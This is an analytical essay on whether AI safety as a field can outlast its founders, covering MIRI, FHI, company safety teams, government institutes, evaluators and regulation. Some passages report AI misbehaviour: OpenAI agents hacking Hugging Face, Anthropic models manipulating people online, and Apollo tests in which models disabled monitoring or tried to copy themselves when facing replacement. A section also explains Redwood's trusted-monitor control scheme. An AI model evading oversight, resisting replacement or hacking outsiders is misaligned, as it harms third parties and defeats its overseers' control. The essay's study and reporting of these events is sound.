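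MIRI has changed course several times. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and existential risk. In 2013 it moved to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy program, but three years later Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the program had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, publicly disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength.

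MIRI stopped relying on Yudkowsky for day-to-day management long ago. Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the case studies of growing fields, ran it for three years before Soares took over (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). In 2023 Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI said the new titles partly reflected what people there had been doing for years. Even the agent foundations agenda was mostly Soares's work, according to MIRI's *Our Team*.

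MIRI's public communication still depends heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its main project in 2025 was their best-selling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the race to build superintelligence. MIRI (2025) counted both men among roughly seven people on its communications team, and wanted to hire more spokespeople. The governance team is more independent. In June 2026, MIRI announced that the team had six new papers to present at ICML that year. A staff member, Aaron Scher, wrote one of the institute's public statements that fall, but Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on behalf of MIRI.

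Fundraising has been harder. MIRI expected to finish 2025 with $10 million in reserve after spending about $7.1 million. It set a $6 million target for its first fundraiser in six years, but said it did not know how many past donors would fund communications and policy work. It raised just over $1.8 million. Even if that excludes a $1.6 million matching grant, the total was $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so without other income its money would last 20 months at most. A famous founder and a best seller clearly did not guarantee an income, though the change of strategy may have put some donors off.

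The rest of the field continued technical research after MIRI moved away from it. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence. MIRI also thought most alignment researchers were working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". Yet the numbers of technical staff and safety papers kept rising, even after Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers would probably fail. This is the best evidence that AI safety no longer depends on its most famous founder's judgment.

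### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed with its founder, Nick Bostrom, still in charge. It began in 2005 with enough money to pay a few people for three years, a small part of the more than £70 million that the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave to Oxford. Bostrom wanted to free his researchers from teaching and other distractions, and he protected his own time just as closely. Asterisk reports that, by all accounts, he spent little of it on relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. The faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's staff cared more about new ideas that might improve the world.

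Relations worsened as the institute outgrew the faculty. Its staff invented a unit of administrative work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. University officials complained too, about unapproved email accounts, missing risk assessments and a visitor's SIM card that nobody had canceled. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, which cut it off from new money even though it still had willing donors.

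In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the institute's program for young researchers, resigned. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 while it investigated a racially offensive email he had sent in 1996. The university concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Senior staff discussed leaving management to a chief executive, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether, but none of these plans succeeded.

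Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024. The closing statement on its website attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds". Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The university's public statement mentions only a regular review of how it organizes research. None of these accounts explains why the faculty imposed the freeze.

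In its final report, the institute acknowledged that it might have needed to pay more attention to university politics and social relationships, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. A comparison with the Global Priorities Institute supports this. That institute studied similarly large questions in the same faculty, but in a more conventional academic style, and it lasted longer. Bostrom's management was probably part of the problem, although a university that wanted to keep his institute could have pressed for someone else to run it.

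The closure hardly interrupted the research, and the institute's researchers had far more places to go than von Foerster's graduates did. Toby Ord went to work on AI governance at another Oxford institute that Martin had funded, and Anders Sandberg joined a new center for the study of the long-term future. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Jan Leike, who had left much earlier, led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute that closed, had already become independent.

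### Russell, Christiano and the record of succession

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. As an established computer scientist, he had an easier position at his university than Bostrom had among Oxford's philosophers. But the center is built around one professor, as were the cybernetics centers that failed, so its durability will be tested when Berkeley has to replace him.

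Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center but has since left it. He joined the US government in 2024 and became head of safety at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton, who like Christiano once worked at OpenAI, now runs the research center, Transformer reports. One of the center's projects became METR, a separate nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Christiano's ideas still get attention without the organization behind them. In November, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommended a podcast interview with him and linked to his Hinton Lectures.

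| Organization | Change of leader | Did it outlive its founder's departure? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Computer Laboratory | Von Foerster retired in 1976 | No, it closed that year |
| MIRI | Muehlhauser to Soares in 2015, Soares to Bourgon in 2023 | Yudkowsky gave up management but stayed |
| Future of Humanity Institute | None | Bostrom was still director when it closed in 2024 |
| Alignment Research Center | Christiano to Hilton | Yes |
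| Center for Human-Compatible AI | None so far | Not yet tested |

Only the Alignment Research Center has clearly passed the test, and one success is weak evidence. The table also omits dozens of younger organizations, many of which have probably never had to replace a leader.

### Do today's agendas still rest on the founders' writings?

Researchers have largely replaced the founders' methods but kept many of their questions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that an AI system might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. Lu Wang's comparison of watched and unwatched models in effect tested a version of this worry, and other researchers can repeat the test without having read Bostrom.

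The Future of Humanity Institute went through the same change. Its early AI safety papers include one from 2012 on how to confine a system that only answers questions. By 2021, Owain Evans and others there were writing about how to make AI systems truthful, and Evans helped create a test of truthfulness that leading developers still use. Developers can use the test even if they reject everything Bostrom has written about the far future.

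Founders may have had a more lasting influence on what researchers expect to find. Transformer quotes a paper criticizing research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The critics compare this research to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, when confirmation bias misled scientists. They complain that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the scheming papers, and that everyone in it belongs to a community that had long argued superhuman AI might be near.

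This is a fair warning about how to read ambiguous experiments, but events have since weakened it. On the first anniversary of the MIRI book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies that summer. Those agents may not have been scheming in the strict sense, but researchers' expectations cannot explain a break-in at a company that was not part of any experiment.

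### Too few founders?

Some people who run AI safety organizations think the field has too few founders and respects them too little. They argue that a good founder can recruit and employ dozens of people, while a researcher adds only one person's work. Yet researchers tend to have higher status and better pay, so talented people have little reason to start organizations. The people most worried about catastrophe also tend to be cautious, which makes them poorly suited to being founders. Some funders have also deliberately held back the growth of young organizations.

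They cite figures from the mentoring program MATS. In 2025 its applications from would-be researchers were growing 80 percent a year and those from would-be mentors 120 percent, but the number of working researchers was growing only 25 percent. At that rate there would be about six times as many researchers after eight years. A tenfold increase in that time would require growth of 33 percent a year, and a hundredfold increase 78 percent.

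These figures show a bottleneck, but the shortage could be of good ideas or experienced managers as much as of founders. Rapid growth might also lower the quality of research. The people who make this case are often founders themselves, and would benefit if funders agreed with them. Their complaint about cautious funders is weaker than it was in 2025, now that Coefficient has made large grants to two new organizations, Resolution and Tsimerman's institute.

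The history of cybernetics supports their view, however. Wiener made the word famous, but von Foerster built a laboratory that trained students, and few other cyberneticians built anything like it. More organizations would also make AI safety less dependent on any one founder, though each would at first depend on its own. A founder's colleagues need time to prepare for a handover. Bourgon had been at MIRI for eleven years when he took over, whereas Bostrom's staff were still discussing a chief executive when Oxford closed the institute.

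## Do safety teams inside AI companies give the field a lasting home?

Von Foerster trained cyberneticians at Illinois, but few organizations wanted to hire them. Someone who wants to study alignment today can apply to several large companies. These jobs come with a salary and colleagues who work on the same problems, and they don't depend on a university department or a donor. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary.

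Companies also control the chips and models that safety researchers need. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, which no university could afford, and developers let few outsiders look inside their best models. But a company job doesn't guarantee access, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

The strongest argument for a lasting home is that the companies need the work. Constantin reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) that OpenAI canceled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September 2026 after it failed the company's safety tests. A company that makes launches depend on such tests has to employ people who can design and interpret them, whatever happens to charitable funding. Information theory lasted partly because electrical engineers had telephone lines to improve,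 and AI products may sustain safety research in the same way.

But a developer can operate with hardly any safety staff. According to Mentat, Parmy Olson counted two or three at Elon Musk's xAI in March 2026, and about 200 at OpenAI. The need for safety work evidently depends on what a company's leaders, customers and regulators ask for, and that can change.

### The teams in late 2026

Subtracting OpenAI and xAI from Olson's total of 373 safety staff leaves about 170 for Anthropic and the fourth company, presumably Google DeepMind. All 373 together made up 3.4 percent of the four companies' employees. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026, so it would have needed almost 200 more safety staff to keep its own proportion the same.

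Outsiders know little about whom the teams report to, which matters because a safety manager may find it harder to delay a product if their boss is responsible for it. The teams' names give some idea of what they do. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science and Samuel Marks leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. Mrinank Sharma, who led a third group, Safeguards Research, resigned in February 2026 with a public warning about global risks, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Google DeepMind's teams include Neel Nanda's interpretability group.

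OpenAI's safety team writes the reports that accompany major launches. In 2023, the company set up a Preparedness team to track catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The team's first head moved to other work and the next also left the post, but OpenAI kept the team's written framework and published a second version.

In 2026 the teams also had real incidents to explain. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also links to Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which its models manipulated people on the internet.

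### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023. The team's job was to solve alignment before anyone built a system too powerful to control. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, as the law and security site Lawfare recounts. The company later explained that it meant 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over several years. If OpenAI's total computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of it.

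Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike said that his researchers had been struggling to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, was saying that resignations had decimated OpenAI's research on the dangers of human-level AI. Fortune (2024) listed eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

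OpenAI has since closed at least two other teams. AGI Readiness advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. OpenAI disbanded it later in 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reports that his close colleague Rosie Campbell then left too. The Mission Alignment team focused more on OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity than on technical alignment. The company disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its members to other groups, according to a critical blog post, Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026).

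| Team | How long it lasted | How it ended | What became of its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | About 10 months, to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned | Leike went to Anthropic; many others left OpenAI over the next few months |
| AGI Readiness | Until 2024 | Its head resigned | Brundage and Campbell left OpenAI |
| Mission Alignment | 16 months, to February 2026 | OpenAI reorganized | Other OpenAI groups took them in |

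Two of the three teams closed when their leaders left, as most cybernetics programs did. Superalignment and Mission Alignment lasted far less time than the Illinois laboratory, which ran for eighteen years. But people who left OpenAI had much better prospects than von Foerster's students. Fortune (2024) wrote that Leike moved to Anthropic to do "basically the same job", and suggested that a reputation for safety was helping companies compete for scarce researchers.

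Superalignment's members therefore found a more lasting home in the industry as a whole than at OpenAI. But other companies can take in researchers only while they aren't in trouble themselves. Anthropic could hire people from OpenAI in 2024 because the trouble was confined to OpenAI. A crash in AI shares could make every company cut its research at once.

### Which research questions last?

Some of Superalignment's research outlasted the team. One of its main projects tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, since people will face a similar problem if AI becomes more capable than they are. The researchers trained a strong model on a weak model's answers, including its mistakes, and measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities the strong model closed.

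Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model gets 90 percent right if it learns from correct answers. If the strong model instead learns from the weak model's answers and gets 75 percent right, it has closed half of the gap between 60 and 90 percent. Researchers can repeat this experiment with any pair of models, so it does not become outdated when a particular product does. Leike said his new team at Anthropic would continue this work.

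A team at Google DeepMind survived but, Transformer reports, pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. The reasons Nanda gave in San Diego were mainly scientific, and a university group might have made the same decision. But a company has an additional motive to prefer methods that soon prove useful, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much that influenced the decision.

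Researchers at the companies used to face less commercial pressure. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from it, and that there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use. He thought it would probably be harder to stay insulated now.

The work that companies need most regularly is testing each new model. This will continue as long as they release models and care about the results, but most of the results soon go out of date. A new product can also weaken an existing safety method. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised concerns that the model would be harder to monitor for bad behavior. Changes like this give safety teams more to do, and may leave researchers too busy with the next launch to study problems that are several years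 away.

### What companies let their researchers publish

A company can employ safety researchers for years without letting outsiders see everything they find. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than its quality.

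The former employee said this also affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not release. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

Uneven review can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a team completes ten reassuring studies and ten worrying ones, and the company approves nine of the reassuring studies and five of the worrying ones. Then 36 percent of the published papers are worrying, compared with 50 percent of the completed studies. Readers cannot correct for this unless the company reveals how many studies it held back.

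The testimony about OpenAI's review comes from one or two former employees, who may have had unusually bad experiences. One of them feared professional retaliation, which could also explain why few others have spoken. Companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone misuse a model, and they publish some embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did about its models' behavior online. Still, company teams are better at employing researchers than at giving the field a reliable public record, because the people who approve the papers work for a business that has a stake in the conclusions.

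### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Early in September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, so his departure did not shrink Anthropic's safety teams. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

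Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the risks but raced ahead because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with much of this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them toward better behavior. Nolan notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that most earlier criticism from departing researchers had been about OpenAI.

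OpenAI then lost an experienced member of its safety team. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its launch safety reports, explained his resignation in an October essay for The Atlantic. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking but said the company could not take enough care while it rushed from one launch to the next. OpenAI's usual approach is to release a product, look for problems and improve the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

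Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson, after three and a half years at OpenAI, was by his own account one of its longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring explains much of his seniority, since most people at a fast-growing company are new. But a safety team needs people who remember earlier mistakes, and OpenAI seems to have few such people.

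OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability need not conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better.

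That summer, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

### Should safety researchers leave?

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to release. Bengio also warns about motivated reasoning, writing that for years he played down the dangers of AI so that he could continue the work he loved.

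Bengio accepts that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, and says he is not judging those who stay. He also has an interest in whether they leave, because he hopes some will join nonprofits such as LawZero, which he founded in 2025 to build safe AI.

The argument for staying is that safety staff can influence the company. They can find a dangerous flaw before the company releases a model, argue for delay in internal meetings, and develop precautions that competitors may copy. If one of them leaves, the company can hire someone less worried. Benton says many safety researchers he knows at AI companies feel trapped by this reasoning, because staying might mean taking part in enormous harm.

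The same reasoning can keep everyone where they are while the race continues. Bengio quotes Coxon, who told Time that the mood at the companies was one of near "resignation". In Coxon's account, people there accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible, even if they think there is a decent chance that it will all go wrong.

Bengio and many of the people he is addressing agree that the risk is serious and mainly disagree about how much safety staff can change. The canceled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the case for staying, but it is only one decision about one model, and OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to avoid another incident. The attack on Hugging Face supports Bengio, because it happened at the company with the most safety staff in Olson's count.

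If the companies' safety researchers left en masse, donors could probably pay for their work. At $1 million a year each for pay and computing, Olson's 373 people would cost $373 million a year, about a fifth of what the funders in Manifund's table expected to give in 2026. But most of that money already has other uses, and no donor can buy access to a company's unreleased models. The researchers would need the company's permission to study those models, as do the outside evaluators who now work inside some companies.

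### Loyalty beyond the employer

Ben-David and Collins thought that a field begins when people see it as their occupation. Joe Benton's career fits this description because he stayed in the field when he changed employers. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the testing nonprofit METR, and he presented the move as another way to work on the same danger. Benton also writes that Hubinger, his manager at Anthropic, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. By contrast, Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

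Concern about AI risk also extends well beyond the safety teams. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Even if all of Olson's 373 safety staff had signed, they would have made up less than 30 percent of the signatories. The letter is good evidence that many employees will publicly support a cause that could cost their companies money, but weaker evidence of a profession, because an engineer can sign it without wanting a career in AI safety.

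Pay can weaken this independence. Many company researchers are paid partly in shares, so they may lose money if they persuade the company to delay a product. People are poor at noticing their own biases, so researchers who say this doesn't affect their judgment may be wrong. Friendships and the status of a job at a leading company may influence them just as much.

Loyalty to the field can also conflict with duties to an employer. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was, and early coverage included no statement from the researchers (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts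 Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the allegation is true or, if it is, why the researchers shared the information.

Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, but strict secrecy makes it harder for safety researchers at different organizations to check one another's work. The Macy participants returned to separate disciplines after each meeting, while company safety researchers work on similar problems at rival firms. These researchers can keep a shared profession only if their employers let them discuss enough of their findings.

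## Do nonprofit and government institutes give the field a lasting home?

Talk of a "cybernetics gap" helped bring about the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. It followed talk of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the 1960 presidential election. Umpleby thinks the Cold War had more to do with the society's founding than any wish to continue the Macy conferences, which had ended in 1953.

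The society's first directors included John Ford of the CIA, Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission and Douglas Knight of IBM. According to Umpleby's *ASC History*, the society grew out of a discussion group that was already meeting monthly in the late 1950s, so rivalry was not its only motive. McCulloch became the society's first elected president, and a National Science Foundation grant helped start the *Journal of Cybernetics*. Neither of Umpleby's histories mentions the government paying for research posts or students through the society.

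The society held conferences on five topics in its first ten years and then nearly collapsed. It lost its journal, which public money had helped to start, in arbitration. Its officers in Washington quarreled with one another, and a rival American Cybernetics Association appeared in Philadelphia. Nobody held a cybernetics conference in the United States between 1974 and 1980. The two groups merged in 1979, keeping the older group's name and the newer group's bylaws.

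The reunited society had fewer than 400 members in most years, and about 100 after it narrowed its focus in 1987. It had very little administration, and until 1995 its office moved every three years to wherever the new president worked. Each new president had to set up a membership database, open a bank account and learn how to file a nonprofit's tax return.

Fear of the Soviet Union helped create an organization for cybernetics, but it did not sustain the field. Officials who wanted to keep up with Soviet research could learn a good deal from meetings and newsletters, and they had no particular need for young cyberneticians. Governments have made a stronger commitment to AI safety, because they now employ researchers directly. In the United States, though, rivalry with another country is again a large part of the reason they do.

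### The British institute

Britain's Conservative government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research met no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that required very sensitive national security knowledge.

In February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) explains that the new name reflected a focus on crime and on serious risks with security implications. The government also said the institute would not work on freedom of speech. But the institute's work changed less than its name did. Security testing had been part of the plan from the start, and the institute still pays outside researchers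 to work on alignment.

Ministers also defend the institute on economic grounds. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Kyle's argument that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI unless it mitigated the risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) combines protection from threats with help for British AI companies. This gives the institute support from people who care little about existential risk, but they may lose interest if safety work slows the companies down.

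The institute has more than 100 technical staff, but no law of its own establishes it. It is a research organization inside a government department and cannot force a company to hand over a model. Ministers could merge it with another body or close it without passing a law, and they have already rearranged the departments around it. Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), an October speech by the AI minister, came from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, when the institute's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's website still listed the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent.

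Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on AI agents, but describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, and they might share less if it could use the results to block a launch.

### The American center

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. Lutnick also told it to defend American technology against burdensome foreign rules.

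In 2026 the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and lost two directors. The government hired the first in April and fired them within days. The second, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

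In the fall, officials at the center began reporting informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to transfer three senior officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Defenders say that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. They may be right in the short term, but an office that gains influence this way can lose it when the president changes or loses interest. Readers also can't check whether the critics' fear is justified while the center publishes nothing.

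The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets. If each employee cost $250,000, the $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times the center's yearly funding to AI safety.

Almost everyone involved says the center needs more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked for a larger budget for the center. Yet its budget was still $10 million in November.

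The administration did ask Congress to raise the center's 2027 budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The money would pay for tests of cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers and for analysis of Chinese models. The stated purpose includes America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", which resembles the thinking behind the cybernetics gap. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 28 percent, excluding congressional earmarks. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise. Even with a bigger testing center, that expertise would be harder to rebuild while NIST as a whole shrinks.

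### Other countries

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have also set up AI safety institutes or given the job to existing bodies. Most are small. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. South Korea put its institute inside a public electronics laboratory, and France coordinates several existing agencies without creating a new legal body. Having many institutes protects the field against a bad decision in any one country, but few could take over the British institute's work if it closed.

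In December 2025, the international network that links the institutes replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The institutes seem to be giving up the name while keeping much of the content, the reverse of Soviet cybernetics, which kept its name after its content had become vague. This is the better outcome for the people they employ, but it may still weaken the field's identity, since a young researcher at a security institute can easily come to think of themselves as a security specialist.

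### METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research

Three of the best-known independent organizations test AI systems or develop ways to keep them under control. METR, in Berkeley, has been independent since 2023 and is known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then give the same tasks to an AI system. The system's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take people an hour, 50 percent of those that take four hours and 20 percent of those that take sixteen would have a time horizon of four hours.

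Apollo Research, which opened in London the same year, specializes in tests for scheming. In a 2024 study, its researchers gave six models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their developers would help achieve it. In some tests, a model came across documents about plans to replace it. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by disabling a monitoring system or trying to copy themselves elsewhere. The researchers had often told the models to pursue the goal at all costs, so the results are better evidence of what the models could do than of how they normally behave.

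Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, does more research than routine testing. It mainly studies AI control, or ways to use a capable model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In one approach, a weaker but trusted model reads the stronger one's work and flags the most suspicious parts for people to check. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, one of which contains a deliberate security hole, and people have time to inspect 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If the trusted model includes the bad program in the 20 it rates most suspicious half the time, their chance rises to 50 percent.

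All three organizations have relied on charitable grants, which leaves them open to the kind of shock that closed von Foerster's laboratory. But they produce work that outsiders regularly need, which his laboratory did not by the end. Developers publish the evaluators' findings when they release models, and governments use similar methods.

Taking money from AI developers would make evaluators less dependent on donors but more dependent on the companies they judge. METR's policy has been to refuse payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The policy protects METR's independence, but it also means that high demand for its work doesn't bring in money to pay its staff.

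### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

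OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed on a scope of work with each of four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialize in understanding how AI systems behave and work internally. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

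A company's right to delay a report can matter as much as its right to redact one. If assessors find a serious flaw two weeks before a launch and publish six weeks later, people will have used the model for a month before they can read the warning. Readers of a redacted report can at least see that the company has withheld something, if the assessors mark the redactions.

These are much better terms than outside researchers had before. The assessors can see unreleased models and talk to the people who built them, and they don't need the approval of the publicity staff who reviewed papers at OpenAI. They can also compare what a company publishes with what it knows, which directly addresses selective publication.

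Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners get theirs from the law, and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. But METR is better placed in one way, since bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

A few weeks earlier, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had objected in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. The new agreements give assessors more access, but each company still picks its own. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even with a guaranteed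 right to publish. METR is also on both companies' lists, so a funding crisis at that one nonprofit would weaken the checks on both.

### Does the law create steady demand?

The law could give safety experts work that doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including with deliberate attacks. The Act presumes that these additional duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

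A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless they show that a model is similar to one already found safe, or unless they cannot find anyone qualified. A shortage of qualified evaluators could therefore excuse companies from using them, which gives Europe an interest in training more.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. That would pay for a safety team of 60 people for ten years, at €1 million a year for each employee, so hiring the team is the cheaper choice if the company expects the Commission to act.

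California's law, in force since January 2026, carries much smaller penalties of at most $1 million per violation, about what one safety researcher might cost in a year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models before releasing them and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that obeys is probably more worried about publicity and whistleblowers than about the fine. A similar law in New York, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

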